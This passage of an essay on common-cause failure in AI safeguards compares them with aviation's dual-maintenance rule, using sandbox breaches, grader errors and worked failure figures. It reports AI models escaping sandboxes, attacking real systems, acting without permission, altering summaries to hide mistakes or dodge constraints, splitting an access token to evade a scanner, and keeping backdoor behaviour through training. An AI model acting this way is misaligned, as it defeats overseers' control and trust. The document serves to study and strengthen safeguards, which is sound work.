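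All the runs used one network, so the 0.620 baseline already includes whatever that network contributes to common failure. The result means that pairing the detectors added nothing measurable to the weaknesses of the model they guarded. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that testing the effect of the shared network would require changing it and keeping the safeguards the same.

The guard model let through only 3% of the harmful requests in the main test, and its correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110. A safeguard that blocks nearly everything has almost no failures to compare, which pushes the correlation towards zero whatever its origin, so the low correlations can't safely be credited to its being a separate network.

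Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards in combination. When they used six together, without the guard model, harmful answers still got through in 57.3% of attempts. They had predicted 47.3%, based on the requests on which all six had failed separately. The best single safeguard of the six let through 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 7.4 points, less than half the predicted reduction. But the full set, including the guard model, refused 83% of a sample of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the unprotected model.

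If the shared network causes the correlation between safeguards, using a model with stronger safety training should lower it when the safeguards are otherwise unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.285, as predicted. But the baseline fell slightly further, from 0.620 to 0.304, and its three estimates ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, because the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only about 15 of the 100 requests.

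## What a limit on dual maintenance would ask of AI safeguards

In 2026 one fault affected four AI developers through a contractor they all used. Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, measures how well AI models can break into computers by having them attack simulated networks. Some of those networks were connected to the internet, though none should have been, and models from all four developers attacked real systems.

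### One contractor and four developers

Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because Irregular had misconfigured the test, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that OpenAI described a similar mistake on 4 August, in an exercise that should have been offline. Google was the last to disclose. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, writes that Irregular told all four companies in late July and regards their breaches as a single issue.

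Anthropic blamed its incidents on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which left machines running its Claude models open to the internet although the models' instructions described them as offline. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Two other incidents from that summer had different origins. OpenAI's agents got online through a software vulnerability before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own research systems during an evaluation.

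Irregular had some incentive to count the breaches as one problem. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that the company published an account of its mistake that omitted the total number of attacks on real systems, and that a computer scientist accused it of making several compromises sound like one. Irregular also declined to tell Martin whether other customers had the same fault. But Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each described machines that were online by mistake, so the evidence for a shared cause does not come only from Irregular.

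Because the four developers were not backups for one another, the nearest aviation equivalent is a supplier that ships the same bad part to four airlines. Within each test, though, one mistake weakened two protections. The barrier between the model and the internet was missing, and the models generally thought the real computers were part of the exercise, so whatever they had learned about not attacking real companies was less likely to restrain them. This confusion does not explain everything, since in some of Anthropic's tests the model found evidence that its target was real and continued.

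### A grading error in several models

A training error can spread through one developer's products in a similar way. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. An automated grader that scores the model during training should not be given this reasoning. If the grader has access to it, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score regardless of what the model goes on to do.

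*OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, an online news digest, reports that OpenAI disclosed an error of this kind on 7 May 2026. Graders had seen the reasoning of several models from different generations, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and some of the Instant and mini versions. OpenAI saw no clear signs that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. The digest is a secondhand and fairly weak source, so its list of models may not be fully accurate. OpenAI's later advice to developers includes the matching precaution of hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

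This error resembles Eastern's missing O-rings more closely than the Irregular case does, because it could damage two safeguards of the same model. Training would reward the wrong thing, and the monitor would read reasoning that the model had learned to make look acceptable. A better monitor would not help much, because the fault would be in the text it reads.

Developers also build several models from one base model. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and pushed ahead on tasks without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to make later GPT-6 models from the same base. Starting again from the base would remove the problem if it arose in the later stages of training, but the successors would probably inherit it if it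 came from the base.

### The rule carried over

The American limit on dual maintenance, and the reporting rules that go with it, have rough equivalents for safeguards.

| For engines | For AI safeguards | What the safeguards could still share |
|---|---|---|
| A list of systems whose failure could endanger the flight | A list of safeguards that back one another up against the same harm | A component that nobody listed, such as a network setting |
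| No identical work on both engines in one visit | No retraining of two listed safeguards in one update | The data and grader, if the next update uses them again |
| A different technician for each engine | A different team or model family for each safeguard | Public training text, labels, the written policy |
| A supervisor for a single technician | A reviewer who examines the data and grader before training | The reviewer's trust in the same tools |
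| A ground test | A test whose cases and marking come from outside the pipeline | Faults that the testers did not think of either |
| Shutdown reports and a review for common causes | Pooled reports of safeguard failures | Failures that nobody detects |

A developer would be tempted to exempt small changes, such as edits to a monitor's instructions, an alert threshold or a network setting, just as the FAA exempts topping up oil. Irregular's mistake was of this kind, so a limit only on retraining would not have covered it.

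Staggering updates to AI safeguards also takes more care than staggering engine maintenance. A crew notices within the hour when an engine loses its oil, but a classifier gives no sign when it misses a harmful request, so the fault is dormant. Leaving a month between two updates therefore achieves little unless the older safeguard examines everything the newer one lets through and somebody compares the results.

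Some joint changes are hard to avoid. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its agents with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). The classifiers pass concerns to automated investigators. Each classifier fits one network, so a developer probably has to retrain it whenever the model changes. The exception would then apply at every release, much as Eastern could have claimed it every night. The developer could still leave one safeguard unchanged during each release, such as a monitor that reads only text.

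Using a different team provides less separation than it appears to. Ghanem points to IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, which defines an independent checker as separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially. Two companies could meet all three conditions while licensing the same AI model, and so have the same blind spots. A new team that gets its data and labels from the same source as the first can also introduce the same faults.

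Ghanem similarly argues that a human reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

### What a ground test would look like

Eastern could have found its leaks with a long enough test, without knowing why the rings were missing. The closest equivalent for AI is to plant faults and count how many each safeguard catches. Security researchers already do this. For a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, organisers planted 63 flaws in software, and the finalists' automated systems found 54, or 86%. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, but there is no way to tell what share of the real flaws that was.

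How long the test lasts matters here too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, whose misbehaviour the company's existing tests had missed. Asked to post some results only to Slack, the model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment that confines it), found a vulnerability and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the barrier, and a test that ended after ten minutes would have missed the new model's escape.

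OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows an entire task. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of recorded failures with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Real incidents make good tests because they do not come from the grader that trained the safeguards. But they include only faults that somebody has already noticed, and the model does not always repeat its original actions in a replay.

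OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds a method that searches for unknown faults. The company gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks until a model misbehaves, which also shows whether the safeguards would notice. Among other things, the auditors have caught models using other people's credentials. But an auditor built from the same pipeline as the model could share its blind spots, and would then never try the cases that matter.

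Unlike a leaking seal, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI expected models that often reason about being tested to behave better in tests, but found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests had some value. A test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a developer cannot keep using the same set of planted faults.

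### A model, its classifier and its monitor

Suppose a developer protects an assistant with refusal training, a classifier and a monitor, and harm results only if all three miss a request. If each misses 4% of harmful requests, independently of the others, then 64 in a million harmful requests get past all three.

The developer then builds a new grader to label training examples. By mistake, the grader labels harmful requests as harmless when a user has split them into innocent-looking steps. These make up 1% of harmful requests. A safeguard trained on the new labels misses all of them and otherwise performs as before.

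| Safeguards retrained on the new labels | Harmful requests that get past all three, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Classifier | 79 |
| Classifier and monitor | 463 |
| Classifier, monitor and model | 10,063 |

Without a limit on dual maintenance, the developer retrains all three safeguards in one update, and about 160 times as many harmful requests succeed. Tested separately, the safeguards would look fairly normal, because each one's miss rate has risen only from 4% to about 5%. A developer who tested each on different requests and multiplied the miss rates would expect about 120 failures per million.

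Under the limit, only the classifier changes at first. The old model and the old monitor still stop all but 16 of the 10,000 split requests, and the developer has a record of what the classifier missed. If users send 1,000 harmful requests a week, the classifier's misses rise from 40 a week to about 50, which could be chance. After four weeks, there would be about 200 misses instead of the expected 160. That is unlikely to be chance, and somebody reading the misses might notice the split requests. If nobody reads them, the developer retrains the monitor on the same labels the following month and the model a month later, and ends up at 10,063 anyway.

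A second team would make no difference if it built the monitor from another company's model but trained it on the same labels. If the team wrote its own labels and they didn't have the same gap, the figure would be 463 even with all three safeguards retrained.

For the ground test, people who have never used the grader write 300 harmful requests, and the developer gives all 300 to each safeguard. On average, about three of these would be split requests, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. All three safeguards would miss the same request by coincidence in only about one in 50 such tests, so even one joint miss would be good evidence of a shared cause. If the gap covered 0.1% of harmful requests instead of 1%, the developer would need about 3,000 requests for the same chance of finding it. If the developer instead drew the requests from those that the grader had labelled harmful, none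 would be split, and the test would not reveal the problem however many it used.

### What developers and researchers propose

OpenAI set out its approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after several incidents with its agents. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally each would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that developers will struggle to match the rigour of those industries.

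Several of the recommendations relate to shared causes of failure. Developers should review training data by hand as well as with AI agents. They should also attack every service the model could reach during training, such as an internet cache, to look for weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has also removed some potentially vulnerable shared services from its own research systems.

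IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects. Of the recommendations, this is the closest to tracing Eastern's detectors back to the cabinet. A developer with such records could quickly find out which safeguards a faulty grader had reached. But the records help only after someone has found the fault, and they do not prevent the same grader from being used in two safeguards.

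OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them to be able to stop the run. Thezvi would extend this veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that it is not confined to one level of management. But the reviewers would all read the same document, and if it left out a shared grader, every one of them might overlook it. A recommendation to pause training automatically when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time avoids this problem, because nobody has to understand the cause. The captain of Flight 855 similarly saved engine 2 by shutting it down without knowing what was wrong.

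The recommendations cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. For that stage, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". If one fails, others should prevent harm or raise an alarm. This works to the extent that the layers fail separately. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. These safeguards do not learn from the model's training data, but OpenAI tests them with teams of its own strongest models. The shared origin probably matters less than usual here, because no grader is needed to establish whether a model reached the internet. A weakness that none of those models tries to exploit would remain.

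*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) goes further in treating a common origin as a reason for distrust. It describes a panel of AI validators that votes on each change an AI agent proposes to a company's cloud systems. The panel must mix model families and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. When two validators come from the same family and there is no good evidence about how often they err together, the system assumes that their errors are highly correlated or, at the extreme, that they always coincide. This default resembles the dual-maintenance limit, because anyone who wants to rely on two similar units has to show that they fail separately.

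He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios. A single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the mixed panel approved 0.3%. If three validators each had the single validator's error rate and made independent errors, all three would approve an unsafe change about 0.6% of the time, so the result is plausible. The test does not show how much of the gain came from mixing families, because the panel also had different roles, weighted votes and vetoes. He and Yu tested their own system and left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, so real operations would probably be harder.

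Dung and Mai argue that safety techniques with unusual weaknesses deserve priority in research, often even over more reliable techniques whose failures coincide with those of other techniques. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch to a different way of training if they discover a problem with the current one.

### Pooled reports

In July 2026 Irregular was the only company that could see all four breaches. Each developer could see only its own, just as each of Eastern's stations saw only its own oil losses, and the public learned of the breaches one at a time over about seven weeks. A shared reporting channel would have brought the four together much sooner.

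OpenAI introduced a disclosure policy on 16 September that lets any employee flag misbehaviour by a model for investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and that it often waited to combine several incidents into one report. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI acknowledges that there is no industry-wide standard and says it hopes to develop common criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, which could be a good place to pool reports.

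Two of OpenAI's six new incidents show what such reports might reveal. An unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it could escape its usual constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to hide mistakes. Both might have done this because they shared a stage of training, or because any model that writes its own summaries has the opportunity. Finding out would require the training records of both models, and a developer outside OpenAI could help only if it knew what those models had in common with its own.

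The reports would also have to include failures that did no harm. Thezvi wants an attempt by a model to count as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Suppose a classifier fails 100 times and the monitor fails for the same reason ten of those times, which makes the common-cause fraction 0.1. If the developer reports only the cases that led to harm, only the ten joint failures appear, and the fraction looks like 1. The developer would conclude that the monitor was useless, although it had caught 90 of the 100 failures. OpenAI warns that its published incidents do not show how often its models misbehave, so nobody can calculate the fraction from them.

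### Where the comparison is weak

Two mechanics may make the same mistake, or one may avoid it by luck. Copies of an AI monitor have identical weights, so a type of request that one copy always misses gets past all of them. Running more copies helps only with errors that vary from one run to the next. However, a developer can learn about every copy by testing one, and can repair them all at once, whereas an airline has to motor each engine separately.

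A more serious difficulty is that there may not be enough separate sources to choose from. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, in which at least 62% had security flaws and the models made broadly the same mistakes. An airline can order O-rings from another manufacturer, but a developer who switches to another model gets one trained on much of the same public text. Part of the answer is to use checks that need no training data, such as software that analyses code by fixed rules or a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, although these cover only the kinds of fault their designers had in mind. Partial separation still helps. In the worked example, a monitor with its own labels cut failures from 10,063 to 463 per million, even though the other two safeguards kept the gap.

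Attackers look for weaknesses that safeguards share, whereas nobody was looking for the gap in Eastern's procedures. If attackers learned about the split requests and used them for half of their attempts, about 500,000 in a million attempts would get past three safeguards trained on the faulty labels. If only the classifier had the gap, about 830 would. Attackers can also create a shared fault. Ghanem cites research showing that they can, at modest cost, plant malicious material in the huge public datasets used for training. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which a model had learned to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared, and three standard training methods used together failed to remove the behaviour.

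The model may also search for holes in its safeguards. In one of OpenAI's long-running tasks, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. A persistent attacker or model can look for a hole in each safeguard in turn, so even unrelated safeguards offer less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Still, finding one request that exploits two unrelated holes is probably harder than exploiting a single hole that both safeguards share.

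Safeguards have no equivalent of the engine shutdown rate, on which the FAA based its approvals. OpenAI notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. Evidence from one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next. This would be a strong objection to copying the 180-minute limit but a weaker one to copying the limit on dual maintenance, which the FAA adopted without a figure for the risk it removed. A developer can likewise put a month between two updates without knowing the common-cause fraction.

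The fraction of misses with a shared cause does matter when a developer decides whether to pay for a second pipeline. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 5% of harmful requests, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that would also make a second safeguard from the same pipeline fail. If the second safeguard is equally good, both fail on about 1.16% of requests. Adding a fully independent safeguard instead would give a lower joint failure rate as long as it missed fewer than 23% of requests, so a much weaker safeguard could be the better purchase. If only one miss in 50 had a shared cause, the independent safeguard would have to miss fewer than about 7%. A developer can get a first estimate of the fraction cheaply by testing its present safeguards on the same planted requests and counting the joint misses.

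Other drawbacks would limit when a weak independent safeguard is worth adding. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. He and Yu's panel typically takes 1.5 to 4 seconds to decide, which is tolerable for a database change but slow for a chat. A weaker safeguard may also block more harmless requests. Dung and Mai call such drawbacks a safety tax, and list unwillingness to accept it among the conditions that could make many techniques fail at once.

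Separate updates also take longer. If a developer finds a vulnerability in all three safeguards, repairing them a month apart leaves two of them vulnerable after the first repair, when attackers may already know about the problem. Airlines face the same choice when an aircraft lands with oil faults on both engines, and the rule lets them repair both and test the work. A developer could do the same in an emergency, provided it did not test the repairs on the data it had just used to make them.
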